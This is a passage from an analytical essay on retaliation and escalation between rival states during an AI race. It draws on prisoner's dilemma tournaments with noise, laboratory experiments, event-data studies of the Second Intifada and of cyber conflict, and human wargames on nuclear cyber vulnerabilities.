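Nuclear weapons could serve as the upper level, with the AI race taking place underneath. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in the 1950s, in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, that deterrence "is not automatic", and AI might make it harder to maintain. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, which a state needs if it is to retaliate after a first strike. The nuclear balance therefore can't be assumed to stay stable during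 an AI race, because the winner might be able to escape retaliation. Generous and colleagues add that the slow pace of weapons programmes makes these weaknesses hard to fix. Construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade.

Bell and Macdonald (2019) apply the stability–instability paradox to nuclear crises in which leaders can control escalation and have little incentive to use nuclear weapons first. They call a crisis a "firestorm" when that incentive is strong and leaders have little control over escalation. An AI race near its end, in which rivals attack each other with software that may spread beyond its target, looks uncomfortably close to a firestorm.

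### How errors below could carry upwards

A more stable upper level should make each small attack less likely to escalate, but the total risk can still rise if it also makes small attacks more common. Suppose two states carry out 200 operations a year against each other's laboratories, each with a 0.1% chance of leading to strikes on data centres. The chance of strikes within the year is about 18%. If clearer thresholds halve the risk per operation and both sides respond by tripling the number of operations, the yearly chance rises to 26%.

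The risk of each operation comes partly from execution errors and misattribution. Even a correctly traced theft is ambiguous, because the same access could be used for sabotage.

Suppose one intrusion in twenty is preparation for a crippling attack, and the victim cannot tell it from theft. The victim would lose 100 if it waited and the attack came, but only 10 if it struck first, so it strikes if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 10%. At 5% it waits. Then a training run fails for no obvious reason, and analysts judge such a failure three times as likely if an attack is under way. The estimate rises to 14%, and the victim strikes. If the victim finds 200 intrusions a year and a hardware fault coincides with 1% of the thefts, it will face a false alarm like this about twice a year, and more often if theft increases.

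## Computer tournaments and laboratory experiments

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments around 1980 in which players made no mistakes, although in theory it does badly when they do. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Each program played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the highest average score won. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 63. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both.

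In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code working again and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so Axelrod might well have announced another winner with different random numbers. Borufsen's program usually copied the opponent's last move. It also had routines for escaping from alternating attacks and from mutual attack, but these were rarely useful because the tournament had no accidental moves.

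The other entrants also helped tit-for-tat. They knew it had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that would cooperate with it. On average, programs refrained from attacking in 75% of their moves.

### Tournaments with mistakes

The first results with noise were mixed. *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments* (Au and Nau, 2006) reports that tit-for-tat still came first when Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance of misperception. When Christian Donninger reran the second with a 10% chance, tit-for-tat came sixth out of 21.

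Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) held a new tournament to find out which strategies cope with noise. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly among the 13 entries. The strategies that did well were generous, meaning they cooperated more often than their partners did. Wu and Axelrod then compared three remedies for noise. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat did even better against players that had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without exposing itself to exploitation. Pavlov was not robust. Wu and Axelrod modeled errors of execution, so their result does not show that contrite tit-for-tat would still work when players mistake cooperation for defection.

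A 2005 competition among 165 programs reversed one move in ten. Tit-for-tat came 33rd and tit-for-two-tats 30th. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, explain that programs did not learn when their own moves had been reversed. Each reversal therefore left the two players with different records of play, much as a false alarm does, and a contrite program would not have known when to show contrition.

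Each contestant could enter up to 20 programs, and the top two places went to contestants who used 19 of theirs to feed points to the twentieth. The best independent program, in third place, was a version of Au and Nau's Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), which is designed to distinguish accidents from deliberate attacks.

DBS starts by assuming that its opponent plays tit-for-tat or something similar. During the game, it builds rules about the opponent, such as "always refrains after we have both refrained". If the opponent breaks a rule that had held without exception, DBS at first keeps acting on the rule and checks the next few moves. If the opponent returns to the rule, DBS treats the violation as an accident. If the opponent breaks the rule several times, DBS revises it and works out its best moves against the new behaviour.

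Au and Nau compare this to an incident in the First World War. After a German salvo interrupted an informal truce, a German infantryman climbed onto his parapet, apologised to the British and blamed the Prussian artillery. In their view the apology was convincing because the infantry had been keeping the peace.

DBS loses a few points by waiting when the opponent really has turned hostile. It also relies on opponents behaving in clear patterns, as most programs do. Generous tit-for-tat's unpredictability protects it from raiders, but would make its accidents harder for DBS to recognise.

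More recent studies have used much larger fields. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) matched 176 strategies against one another with a 5% error rate and repeated the tournament 50,000 times. DBS won at least three quarters of the repetitions. Second and third place usually went to programs that the researchers had trained for noisy games with an evolutionary algorithm. With its default settings, however, DBS did not win when the error rate was 1%.

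In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran tournaments among strategies drawn at random from a pool of 195. About 1,150 of the tournaments had error rates of up to 10%, and DBS won at least half of those it entered. Winners typically refrained again about half the time after an opponent had attacked them while they refrained. Forgiving that often at random would encourage attacks under the standard payoffs, but DBS forgives selectively. Across all entrants, more forgiving strategies tended to rank lower, even with noise.

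Knight and colleagues also reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% error rate. Programs cooperated in 65% of moves instead of 75%, and Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. They point out that the rerun is not quite fair to the original contestants, many of whom would have prepared for errors if the rules had mentioned them.

| Tournament | Error rate | Tit-for-tat's place |
|---|---|---|
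| Axelrod's first, rerun by Axelrod | 1% | 1st |
| Axelrod's second, rerun by Donninger | 10% | 6th of 21 |
| 2005 competition | 10% | 33rd of 165 |
| Harper and colleagues | 5% | below 15th of 176 |
| Axelrod's second, rerun by Knight and colleagues | 1% | below 10th of 63 |

In most of these tournaments, accidental attacks and accidental restraint were equally likely. Curtis Signorino's 1996 simulations of international cooperation also covered asymmetric noise, in which one kind of error is more common than the other. Tit-for-tat pairs do worse when most accidents are attacks, so the tournaments probably overstate how well the strategy performs if false alarms are common and failed operations are rare.

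### How the field decides the winner

An error rate of 1% left tit-for-tat first in one field and below tenth in another, so the error rate cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose a contestant can enter either strict tit-for-tat or a generous version that forgives 20% of attacks. The games are very long and 1% of moves come out reversed. The entrant's average score against each kind of opponent is then:

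| Opponent | Strict entrant | Generous entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Strict tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.89 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2.93 | 2.95 |
| Permanent attacker | 1.02 | 0.82 |

A generous entrant does better than a strict one in a field of strict players and permanent attackers, unless attackers make up more than about 77% of the field. If the other players are generous instead of strict, the strict entrant does better once attackers exceed about 9%. The generous players' forgiveness already ends most accidental exchanges, so the strict entrant gets nearly all the benefit of generosity and loses less to attackers. A government surrounded by forgiving rivals could easily conclude that strict retaliation works.

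Glynatsi and Knight (2020) let the error rate range from 0 to 100% in an earlier version of their study, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*. The top strategies did well mostly at rates above 50%, where a program's actual move is usually the opposite of the one it selected. When the ranking included only rates below 50%, a strategy that never forgives an attack came fourth and permanent attack came 15th. DBS was not in the top 15 in that ranking, though it comes first when rates go no higher than 10%. This fits the theoretical point that very frequent errors undermine the case for restraint.

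*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalysed Axelrod's first tournament and found that the measure of success also matters. Axelrod ranked programs by average score, but they can also be ranked by how many opponents they beat. In Harper and colleagues' noisy tournament, permanent attack was among the best strategies by opponents beaten, with about 157 of 175, while DBS beat about 103. Yet DBS had the highest average score, and permanent attack was not in the top 15 because it spent most of its games in mutual attack. A state that wants to be safe and prosperous should care about the score, but one that believes only the leader in an AI race will matter has reason to count opponents beaten.

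### People playing with noise

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma at Harvard. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so it lasted eight rounds on average. In the main sessions, each move had a one in eight chance of being reversed. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one, and they learned when one of their own moves had been reversed. Execution errors like these are the easiest kind to recover from because both players know which moves were actually played.

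A player who refrained from attacking lost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the session. With a benefit of 3, the game is equivalent to the standard one except that mutual attack gives each player 2 instead of 1. Permanent attack is then the only equilibrium at this error rate, and players refrained in 32% of moves. With the larger benefits, peaceful equilibria exist, and players refrained in 49% to 61% of moves.

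To isolate the effect of noise, the researchers also ran sessions with the largest benefit and lower error rates.

| Error rate | Overall restraint | Restraint right after a partner's first attack | Return to restraint after hitting back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People became more patient when they knew that an attack might be an accident, and many of them later gave this as their reason. With errors in one move in sixteen, this patience kept restraint as common as it was without errors, but at one in eight restraint was less common. Players were also somewhat less patient at the higher rate, which surprised Fudenberg and colleagues.

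The researchers then estimated which of 20 strategies best explained each group's moves. With the largest benefit and an error rate of one in eight, 23% of players seemed to always attack, 20% played tit-for-two-tats and only 7% played ordinary tit-for-tat. At an error rate of one in sixteen, 42% waited for three attacks in a row before they hit back. Hardly anyone played Pavlov, even though it was an equilibrium when the benefit was largest. Patient players seem mostly to have counted attacks rather than forgiven at random, as generous tit-for-tat does.

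That should have made the players as easy to exploit as tit-for-two-tats is, but almost nobody tried. When the benefit was largest, a player who attacked in the first round and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned about 0.2% more than anyone using the strategies people chose. Players had little chance of discovering such a small gain in an hour and a half. An intelligence service with years to study its rival's responses would be more likely to find such a weakness and might gain more from it.

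FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of the finding, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

Other experiments changed what players could see. Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette (2009) hid the partner's move and showed both players the same noisy signal instead. According to Fudenberg and colleagues, players used trigger rules that depended only on the latest signal, much like Green and Porter's cartel. In 2019, Aoyagi and Fréchette, with V. Bhaskar, compared accurate information, noisy public signals and noisy private signals in the same game. Players cooperated in all three conditions and were more lenient when signals were noisy. They did better than the theory of private alarms suggests, although they knew how reliable their signals were.

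*It's the thought that counts* reports a later experiment with the same one-in-eight error rate, in which players could see what their partner had intended. Cooperation rose to about the level found without errors. Most players responded to the intention and ignored the outcome, so unlike contrite tit-for-tat, they mostly did not retaliate for accidents. Governments can't observe a rival's intentions so directly, and the rival's explanation after an attack is much weaker evidence.

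### Hitting back harder than intended

The players in these games could not choose the size of an attack. Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003), in *Two Eyes for an Eye*, tested whether people can match the force of a blow when they try. Six pairs of volunteers took turns pressing on each other's finger through a device that measured the force. The experimenters told each person to match the push they had just received, and neither knew what the other had been told. A motor started the exchange with a push of 0.25 newtons, roughly the weight of a 25-gram object.

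The force grew in every pair, by an average of 38% per turn. This is a response ratio of 1.38, although the participants were trying to keep it at 1. At that rate, a push is about 13 times its original strength after eight turns. An exchange of sabotage with the same ratio would pass a threshold of ten times the original damage on the eighth reply.

Shergill and colleagues traced the growth in force to the sense of touch. In a second experiment, 12 people tried to reproduce a force on their own finger. They pressed too hard when they used their other hand directly, but were much more accurate when they moved a joystick that controlled a motor. The brain predicts the sensations that people's own movements will cause and reduces them by about half, so their own push feels weaker than an equal push from someone else, but this prediction does not operate with the joystick.

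A government that attacks through software is more like the person with the joystick, so the 38% is not an estimate of how fast states would escalate. But two states, like the participants, can escalate while each believes it is only matching the other.

### Students and governments

Fudenberg and colleagues' players earned an average of $22 for a session, including $10 for turning up, and took 1.3 seconds over a typical decision. A head of government deciding how to respond to sabotage has more time and better advice, but must also deal with angry voters and with officials whose careers may depend on the response. It is unclear whether these differences would make a government more or less patient than a student. The players also practised with about eleven partners each in the main sessions, and at some payoffs they learned to begin peacefully more often. Governments have few crises to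 learn from, and they face the same rival each time.

Knowing the error rate probably matters more than the stakes. Suppose 23% of players always attack and the rest intend to refrain in the first round. If one move in eight is reversed by accident, an attack in that round has about a 32% chance of being unintended. If one move in a hundred is reversed, the chance is about 3%. The experimenters told players the rate, so they could judge how patient to be. No one can tell a government how often its rival's malware escapes or its own analysts mistake a hardware fault for an attack. The government has to guess, and it will see hostility in what may be an accident if its guess is too low, or excuse real attacks if its guess is too high.

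The tournaments and the noisy-game experiments also leave out misattribution. Each game has two players, so a player who is attacked knows who did it and needs patience only to tell accidents from hostility. Many of the students waited for a second attack before hitting back, but if a victim of covert sabotage does the same, the second attack may come from somebody else.

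## Event data on reciprocity between states

To see how governments themselves have answered one another's acts, researchers use event data.

### Turning news into numbers

A coder, now usually a program, records a news report as a date, an actor, a type of act and a target. The political scientist Charles McClelland began the World Event/Interaction Survey (WEIS) in the 1960s with about sixty types of act. In 1992 Joshua Goldstein had a panel of international relations scholars score each type for hostility or friendliness, and many later studies use his scale or an adaptation of it.

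| Act | Goldstein score |
|---|---|
| Extend military assistance | 8.3 |
| Make a substantive agreement | 6.5 |
| Meet | 1.0 |
| Denounce | −3.4 |
| Break diplomatic relations | −7.0 |
| Destroy something without injuring anyone | −8.3 |
| Attack militarily | −10.0 |

Researchers add up the scores for all of A's acts towards B in a day, week or month, and do the same for B's acts towards A. The sums can be misleading. Three denunciations total −10.2, slightly worse than the −10 for a military attack. An attack scores −10 whether it kills two soldiers or two thousand, and sabotage that hurt nobody would presumably score −8.3 whether it set a laboratory back an hour or six months.

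WEIS drew on the *New York Times*. Its main rival, Edward Azar's Conflict and Peace Data Bank, drew on dozens of sources for 1948 to 1978. Among the machine-coded collections, GDELT goes back to 1979 and adds new reports every fifteen minutes. ICEWS, which grew out of an American military forecasting project, ended in 2023. Its successor, POLECAT, covers reports from 2018 onwards in several languages and uses language models to code them.

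### Separating reciprocity from inertia

Two states that are hostile to each other this week were probably hostile last week too. Each may be answering the other, or each may simply be carrying on with what it was already doing. A vector autoregression (VAR) tries to separate these by predicting each state's acts from its own past and the other's past together:

$$A_t = c_A + \gamma A_{t-1} + \beta B_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad B_t = c_B + \gamma B_{t-1} + \beta A_{t-1} + v_t$$

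Here γ measures inertia, β measures reciprocity, and *u* and *v* are the parts of the states' acts that the past does not predict. In practice, each state has its own coefficients, and the equations include several past periods. If B's past acts help predict A's acts beyond what A's own past acts predict, researchers say that B's acts Granger-cause A's, a term named after the economist Clive Granger.

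Suppose one pair of states has γ = 0.5 and β = 0.2, while another has γ = 0.7 and no reciprocity. In week 0, B does one unit more harm than usual. The table gives the extra hostility in later weeks.

| Week | A, with reciprocity | B, with reciprocity | Total | A, without | B, without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
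| 2 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The totals are identical, so an analyst who tracked only overall tension could not tell the two pairs apart. An analyst using the VAR could, because A reacts in only one pair. If B added nothing after its first extra unit, A's reaction would eventually total β/(1 − γ) = 0.4 units.

A shared outside cause can still look like reciprocity in a vector autoregression (VAR), for example if a third country's election alarms both states and state A reacts a week before state B.

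### Great powers, the Middle East and Bosnia

*U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (Goldstein and Freeman, 1991) compares three explanations of great-power behaviour: bureaucratic routine, reciprocity, and forecasts of what the other powers will do. It includes China, which earlier studies had mostly left out. Goldstein and Freeman's book *Three-Way Street* reports that the three countries practised reciprocity between 1948 and 1989 and that it helped to bring about cooperation. But much of the event data consists of diplomacy and speeches, so the finding concerns friendly and unfriendly conduct in general. The United States and the Soviet Union almost never attacked each other directly, so the data provide little evidence of how either would have responded to an attack.

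Reciprocity between states does not necessarily lead to cooperation. In *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001) ran vector autoregressions on 12 pairs of Middle Eastern actors and found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs in sustained conflict and in most of the others. However, reciprocity did not predict whether a pair would become friendlier in the long run. They conclude that cooperation grew only where states responded to each other or to the United States, but that such responses were not enough to produce it. This result is expected under tit-for-tat, since two states that copy each other can copy hostility as well as restraint.

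In 1997, Goldstein and Jon Pevehouse studied the Bosnian war and found that Serb forces tended to behave more cooperatively towards the Bosnian government when outside powers acted against the Serbs. This fits the deterrence model better than the spiral model, although NATO chose when to threaten and may have done so when the Serbs were already close to giving way.

*Detecting reciprocity at a global scale* (2018) found reciprocity in many country pairs around the world, using a method that tests whether one time series contains information about another's past. Those pairs punished uncooperative acts more often than other pairs did, but they also returned to cooperation sooner after a single uncooperative act. This resembles generous tit-for-tat, but it could also mean that countries with a lot of trade to lose watch each other closely and make up quickly.

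### Bullying and firm reciprocity in crises

In *Interstate Crisis Behavior* (1993), Russell Leng coded the moves in 40 crises between 1816 and 1980 and classified each government's bargaining strategy. A bullying government answers anything short of compliance with a harsher threat. A reciprocating government answers threats with threats of about the same severity and concessions with concessions, and may make an offer of its own to start the bargaining.

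Leng found that firm reciprocity was the most effective way to avoid both war and a diplomatic defeat. Bullying tended to end in war unless the other side gave in. In an earlier study of six pairs of states that had each gone through three crises in a row, however, he found that the loser of one crisis usually blamed its own lack of resolve and was more coercive in the next. War became more likely with each crisis.

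These results support reciprocity with some flexibility, but a government that already expects or wants war has little reason to make offers, so some of the wars that followed bullying would have happened anyway. The governments Leng studied also knew who was threatening them and what the other side wanted. A victim of covert sabotage may receive no demand, which would leave it with nothing to concede in return for restraint.

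### Who retaliated in the Second Intifada?

The longest argument over a single case concerns the Palestinian uprising that began in September 2000, which commentators routinely called a cycle of violence. In *The Cycle of Violence?*, Jaeger and Paserman (2008) tested that description against daily counts of deaths up to January 2005, by which time the fighting had killed more than 3,200 Palestinians and about 1,000 Israelis. They found that Israeli deaths predicted later Palestinian deaths, but not the reverse, and concluded that Israel retaliated predictably and the Palestinians did not. In the draft of the paper, Jaeger and Paserman (2005) report that the chance of a Palestinian death rose by 7.2 percentage points one day after a fatal attack on Israelis, and by 8.5 points on the fourth day.

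A count of deaths records only the attacks that killed someone. The draft includes the caveat that Palestinians may have tried harder to attack after Israeli violence while Israel, on higher alert, stopped them. A suicide bombing could take weeks to plan, and the bomber had to get past checkpoints. Some of the draft's results also seem to conflict with the idea that Palestinian violence was random. An Israeli death became more likely in the week after a failed Israeli attempt to assassinate a militant leader. After a successful assassination, the number of Israeli deaths fell, perhaps because the group had lost an organiser or because Israeli forces had tightened security.

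In *Both Sides Retaliate in the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict* (2010), Johannes Haushofer, Anat Biletzki and Nancy Kanwisher studied a longer period and counted rockets fired from Gaza as well as deaths. Rocket fire rose sharply after Israel killed Palestinians. The probability of an Israeli death also rose, though the number of deaths did not. Militants can fire a rocket within hours and most rockets killed nobody, so rocket fire is evidence of a wish to retaliate that death counts mostly miss. The researchers suggested that people on each side underestimate how much of the other's violence is retaliation, and so overlook their own part in keeping the conflict going.

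Golan and Rosenblatt (2011), in *Revisiting the statistical analysis of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*, doubted that the pattern of violence was stable enough over the years for a single model. They also pointed out that the usual significance tests can mislead when most days have no deaths and a few have many, and proposed analysing the square roots of the counts. Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher (2011), in *Reply to Golan et al*, answered that they had tested for stability and had let the average vary from year to year. They preferred calendar years to periods marked off by political events because the choice of events would have been arbitrary. They maintained that both sides retaliate.

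Asali, Abu-Qarn and Beenstock, in *The Cycle of Violence in the Second Intifada*, reanalyzed the original data on deaths and found retaliation by both sides without using data on rockets. Part of their case is weak because they started with 14 daily lags, dropped those that looked unimportant, and then tested the rest. If all 14 were noise, four or five would typically remain, and these would pass an ordinary 5% test about half the time. They also attribute the original result to a flawed test, which in their simulations detects a nonexistent Palestinian response 10.6% of the time instead of 5%. That flaw would have made Jaeger and Paserman more likely to find a Palestinian response, so it cannot explain why they found none.

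Asali and colleagues also have better evidence. A model designed for counts with many zeros found a Palestinian response with all 14 lags kept in, and a result that strong would occur only about 1% of the time if there were no response. They also quote the long-run effects from the 2008 paper, which differ less than the conclusion drawn from them suggests. Each Israeli death led to 2.19 more Palestinian deaths, with a standard error of 1.15, and each Palestinian death led to 0.25 more Israeli deaths, with a standard error of 0.15. The first estimate is 1.9 standard errors from zero and the second is 1.7. Israel's response was much larger, but the evidence for it was only slightly stronger on this measure.

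Treating each side as a single actor also hides differences between factions. In *Israel, the Palestinian Factions, and the Cycle of Violence*, Jaeger and Paserman found that Palestinian deaths rose after killings of Israelis claimed by groups linked to Fatah, the ruling party, but found no similar pattern after killings claimed by Hamas and other factions.

*Not a Cycle of Violence* (Abrahams, Berman and colleagues, 2018) analyses episodes of violence instead of using a vector autoregression (VAR). It draws on United Nations security reports on Gaza from 2007 to 2014, timed to within five minutes, and groups rocket and mortar fire and Israeli airstrikes into episodes separated by at least two days of calm. Of 312 episodes, 61% involved attacks by only one side, and fewer than 30% included an attack, a reply and a counter-reply. Gazan militants fired first in 91% of episodes and last in 85%.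 If each episode had provoked the next, the side hit last, usually Israel, should usually have started the next one, but militants usually did. Calm lasted about as long after episodes with counter-replies as after others, so retaliation seems neither to have deterred the next episode nor to have caused it.

| Study | What it counts | Does Israel respond? | Do Palestinians respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
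| Jaeger and Paserman | Daily deaths | Yes | No |
| Haushofer and colleagues, 2010 | Deaths and rockets | Yes | Yes |
| Asali and colleagues | Daily deaths, with other lags and models | Yes | Yes |
| Abrahams and colleagues | Projectiles and airstrikes by episode | In 36% of episodes that Gazans began | In 75% of episodes that Israel began |

According to Abrahams and colleagues, a 2012 study by Laura Dugan and Erica Chenoweth used different data and reached a different conclusion, that Palestinians retaliated while Israeli actions appeared unprovoked.

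Israelis and Palestinians probably both retaliated, but at different speeds and with different weapons. The Gaza data suggest that many attacks drew no response, and that Israel often responded only after five or more attacks. However, these data treat the first projectile or airstrike as the start of an exchange, so if militants fired a rocket because soldiers had shot somebody at the border fence, the rocket would count as the first attack.

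### Cyber operations

Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness built a data set of cyber incidents between rival states. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014), they found that only 20 of 126 pairs of active rivals had used cyber operations against each other between 2001 and 2011, and that most operations did little damage, a pattern they called restraint. In 2016 they combined cyber incidents with weekly event data and found that most kinds of incident had no visible effect on relations between the two states. The exception was denial of service, in which attackers flood a website with traffic until it stops working.

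The public also notices denial-of-service attacks at once. A government that finds a spy in its network can respond in secret, and data taken from the news will include neither the intrusion nor the response. The apparent restraint might be real, or the more serious exchanges might be missing from the data. Both are probably true, because governments can hide some serious exchanges, but an attack large enough to black out a city for weeks would be hard to hide.

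Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov studied the early years of the war in eastern Ukraine, where hackers on both sides were active and often boasted about it. In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), they compared 1,841 cyberattacks with daily reports of fighting. Each side responded to the other's ground attacks with its own, but neither used cyberattacks to respond to the other's cyberattacks or to events on the battlefield. Since the same method detected retaliation on the ground, the lack of a detected response online was not simply a failure of the method.

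The apparent lack of retaliation between hackers could still be a matter of timing. A ground commander can order artillery fire within minutes, while breaking into a well-defended network may take months. Suppose each cyberattack eventually draws 0.9 attacks in return, spread evenly over 180 days. That adds only 0.005 attacks a day, which a daily model is unlikely to detect. The Ukraine data are therefore good evidence against quick tit-for-tat between hackers, but much weaker evidence against slow, prepared retaliation, which a state would probably use against a rival's training cluster.

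### How the record distorts the answer

Covert acts missing from event data make retaliation look weaker than it is. Suppose B's attacks occur at random, each draws an average of 0.9 attacks from A in the next period, and the public learns of 30% of the attacks on each side. An analyst would estimate only 0.27 attacks from A for each attack by B, because most recorded attacks have unrecorded replies and most recorded replies answer unrecorded attacks. Secrecy can also make the wrong state look like the initiator. If A secretly damages B's computers, B openly expels A's diplomats, and A expels B's in return, the data will show B acting first.

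News coverage can create apparent reciprocity where there is none. After a major attack, more reporters arrive, and papers cover minor incidents they would previously have ignored. Recorded hostility then rises on both sides, even if nobody has changed their behaviour. The supplement to *Detecting reciprocity at a global scale* includes simulations in which as much as 90% of the news is biased. The choice of source also matters. Reports from an Israeli research centre, which Abrahams and colleagues used alongside the UN data, explicitly describe 86% of Israeli airstrikes as reprisals, but only 4% of Palestinian launches. The researchers warn that the centre may simply have followed more Israeli sources.

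The length of the period over which events are grouped also affects the result. If every reply comes four days after the attack, about 87% of replies fall in the same 30-day month as the attack they answer. Monthly data would then show both sides attacking in the same month, but not who was answering whom. Jaeger and Paserman found an Israeli response in daily and weekly data, but it was not statistically significant in fortnightly or monthly data.

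Structural vector autoregressions (VARs) assume which way influence runs within a period. *The Dynamics of Reciprocity, Accountability, and Credibility* fits models to Israeli–Palestinian event data that also include American intervention. It uses four sets of assumptions because governments may be responding to their own voters as well as to the enemy. *Verbal attacks on terrorist groups increase violence against civilians* (2024) compares six sets of assumptions for Islamic State (ISIS). It finds that attacks on civilians peaked two days after governments verbally attacked the group, then stayed high for another two weeks. Researchers who counted only physical attacks would have treated that violence as unprovoked.

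Anticipation is harder to correct for, because it can put the effect before the cause. If A learns that B is about to attack and strikes first, B's attack looks like retaliation in the data, although B would have attacked anyway. Jaeger and Paserman give a similar example in which extremists attack to prevent a ceasefire they know is coming. The ceasefire goes ahead and violence falls, so in the model's estimates the attacks appear to have reduced it.

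### Can any estimate serve as a response ratio?

Coefficients based on Goldstein scores can't show whether a state retaliates in proportion, because a state that answers one air strike with three denunciations would appear to have replied in full. The best candidates for measuring this are the "kill-ratios" that Asali and colleagues calculate, which estimate how many deaths one side eventually inflicts for each death it suffers, if the other side doesn't strike back. The researchers' preferred estimates are 1.28 for Israel and 0.086 for the Palestinians.

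Jaeger and Paserman use the response-ratio model's rule for two unequal sides, which is that an exchange grows only if the product of the two responses is above 1. Here the product is about 0.11, so each full round of retaliation would be about a ninth the size of the one before, and the exchange would soon die out.

Yet the fighting lasted for more than four years. If the kill-ratios are right, retaliation accounts for about 1,280 of the 3,200 Palestinian deaths and 275 of the 1,000 Israeli ones. The rest must have had other causes, such as planned offensives, political aims and attempts to wreck negotiations. In the response-ratio model, this means the two sides kept adding new attacks, so the conflict continued even though each exchange faded. A government that inferred from years of fighting that the response ratio was close to 1 could be badly wrong.

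The figure of 0.11 is not a safe estimate for sabotage between states. It leaves out failed attacks and rockets that killed nobody, so it probably understates the Palestinian response. It also gives the net effect of revenge, fear and lost capacity, so a government that wanted revenge but was unable to retaliate would look the same in the data as one that had forgiven its attacker. Finally, both sides usually knew who had attacked them, whereas the victim of covert sabotage may never find out.

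These data also cannot measure how many attacks the threat of retaliation prevented. Jaeger and Paserman found no sign that killing by one side generally reduced later killing by the other, but each side already expected the other to retaliate. An attack that a militant group never planned because it feared retaliation does not appear in any data set. The accidents and false alarms behind some recorded attacks are also hard to identify, because coders record what a state did and seldom know whether it meant to.

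## Wargames with people and with language models

In a wargame, people play the officials of an invented government during an invented crisis. The designer can run the same crisis with many teams while changing one fact for some of them, which is impossible with real crises. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, chose this method because cyberattacks on nuclear forces are rare and highly classified. Their players also argued in groups, as a cabinet does, and wrote down their plans, which gave the researchers evidence of why teams acted as they did.

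The players' choices are still weak evidence about real leaders, and they could mislead in either direction. A player may order a nuclear strike out of curiosity or to make something happen in the game, or may be more careful than a real leader, who has rivals at home and a public that wants revenge. Comparisons between groups are more reliable than totals. If half the teams with a certain weapon act rashly and only a quarter of the teams without it do, the weapon probably made a difference, even if real governments would act rashly far less often than either group. That inference fails if real stakes would change one group's behaviour more than the other's, and researchers can't run the game with real stakes to check.

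### A way into the rival's nuclear command

Schneider and colleagues ran their game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear power, and faced both a mild and a more serious crisis. The researchers randomly assigned whether a team had a way into the computers that control the rival's nuclear weapons (an exploit), and whether its own system had the same kind of weakness (a vulnerability).

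Vulnerable teams showed no sign of rushing to launch first, though much of the earlier literature expected them to be the dangerous ones because a government that may lose control of its missiles has a reason to fire them early. Teams with an exploit took bigger risks, such as putting nuclear forces on alert and planning aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear arsenal, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence. Vulnerable teams were more inclined to let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons or to rely on automated launch. This protects a state's ability to retaliate if it loses contact with its leaders, but leaves fewer people who could stop a response to a false alarm.

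The finding about exploits is the stronger of the two main results. If the groups were of equal size, about 58 teams had a vulnerability. Even if none of them had struck first, the true rate of first strikes could plausibly be as high as about 5%, which would be a very high chance of nuclear war.

### How people judge a cyberattack

For *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider ran a survey experiment in which each person read one version of a story and said what the government should do. They found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a physical attack, even when the harm was the same. Slides from NSI (2018), apparently about the same experiment, list nine versions of an attack on an American power plant, which combine cyber, conventional or nuclear means with different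 kinds of harm, including economic damage and loss of life.

In the response-ratio model, milder replies of this kind would make exchanges fade sooner, provided both sides use only cyberattacks. But if a government answered a hack by bombing something of equal value, the other side's public would probably see this as escalation.

Other surveys had similar results. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports on crisis games and a survey of 800 people. About 52% of respondents chose to de-escalate, 30% preferred a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% wanted escalatory offensive options. *The cyber spiral?*, a Stanford dissertation, found that professionals in the field also regard cyber operations as less escalatory. All of these results concern the response to a single attack, though, and the public may react more strongly to repeated attacks.

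The dissertation also reports that misperception was very common, and that players underestimated their opponents' resolve more often than they overestimated it. Moves that analysts would call signals did little to change players' minds. If leaders respond the same way, a state that replies mildly to calm a rival, or harshly to impress it, may not succeed.

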